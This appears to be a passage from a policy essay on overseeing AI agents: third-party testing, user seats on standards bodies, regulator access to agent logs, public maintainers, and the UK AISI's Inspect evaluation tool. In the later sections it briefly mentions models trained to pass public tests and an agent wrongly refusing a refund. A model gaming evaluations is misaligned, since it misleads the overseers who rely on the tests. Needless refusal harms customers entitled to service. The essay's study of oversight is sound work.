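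Independent tests would show both whether companies have installed a toolkit and whether it stops harm. Malhotra suggests that outside bodies may need to monitor companies and publish the results, because people respond more to how many companies take part than to what those companies do. Testing also creates a security risk. Thoughtworks' article describes a breach that exposed customers' access keys at Braintrust, a service companies use to evaluate their AI systems. Someone also has to pay the testers, and the main objection is that a company that chooses and pays its own tester can look for a lenient one. A regulator could avoid this by assigning testers and collecting the fees itself.

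Standards bodies could also give seats to the people whom agents affect. Gamba and colleagues want formal standing for users and public-interest groups, plus a way to challenge a specification on the grounds that it harms users. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical direction, already says that protocol decisions should favour end users when interests conflict. A seat would cost roughly an engineer's salary, and a foundation might forgo up to $350,000 a year in dues. But one consumer representative on the Agentic AI Foundation's board would be outnumbered by nine company representatives, and nobody can speak for all shoppers. A right to challenge decisions would probably be worth more than the seat, though it would add some delay.

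Regulators could have a right to see agents' records after a complaint or serious incident. Storing the records would cost little. In the earlier example, full records of one day's 100,000 conversations took up 42 gigabytes, which comes to about 7.7 terabytes over six months. At $25 a terabyte per month, storing that much would cost less than $200 a month, although a monitoring company would charge more. The main objection is privacy, because the records would contain customers' addresses and medical details. The risk would be smaller if the records stayed with the company and an official could see only those relevant to a case. Access would achieve little if the regulator had no power to act on what it found.

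Governments could pay maintainers to work on widely used tools in the public interest. Five engineers at $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year, slightly less than three platinum memberships in the foundation. They could write the tests that no vendor has a reason to fund. But other countries and companies might distrust code written by government employees, especially in security software. Government funding also wouldn't give these engineers authority over a project, because its existing leaders decide who may approve changes.

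### Inspect, a tool from a public body

A government can avoid that last problem by releasing its own tool. In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, released Inspect as open-source software. Researchers use it to give a model a series of tasks, score the results and keep a detailed log. Inspect tests systems, while Microsoft's toolkit controls them as they work for customers. A regulator could use Inspect to send a refund agent 1,000 invented complaints, half of them fraudulent, and count how many of the fraudulent ones it paid with Microsoft's toolkit switched on and off. Nobody has published that comparison.

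The institute (AISI) reports that Inspect has more than 240 contributors and that a companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers over 200 ready-made tests. Other governments use Inspect, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, built its own platform on it. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, replaced its internal software with Inspect after a three-month trial. Its post *Apollo is adopting Inspect* cites "features which would take us months to build ourselves" and praises the developers for answering complex questions within minutes or hours. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025) reports that AI companies use the tool too, including Anthropic, DeepMind and the developers of Grok.

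Inspect shows that a public body can write software good enough for experts to choose it without any legal duty. It also gives governments a way to measure AI systems that doesn't depend on a vendor's dashboard. Building such software mainly requires skilled staff over a long period. AISI spent two years building Inspect and the systems around it, and released parts of this work in 2026 with a guide for other organisations.

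Someone also has to keep the tests working after release. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, maintains Inspect Evals, and its maintainers have a page on Manifund, a site where projects look for funding. The page, *Inspect Evals*, lists the British institute, its American counterpart and METR among the users. Public bodies thus rely on tests whose upkeep depends partly on a small non-profit's ability to raise money, which is a good argument for paid public maintainers.

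The main objection to public tools is that they, like vendors' tools, can lock in a list of risks. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) praises the institute for setting the agenda on risks such as AI systems that improve themselves, a subject the study calls somewhat speculative. An institute that looks for catastrophic dangers may pay little attention to ordinary errors, such as an agent wrongly refusing a refund. Developers can also read the public tests and train their models to pass them.

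Inspect meets the conditions of observability and independent infrastructure fairly well, since anyone can read the code and run it on their own computers. Its governance is less open. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* now accepts code only from contributors the maintainers have already approved. Others can report a faulty test and upload logs showing the problem, but the maintainers decide how to respond.
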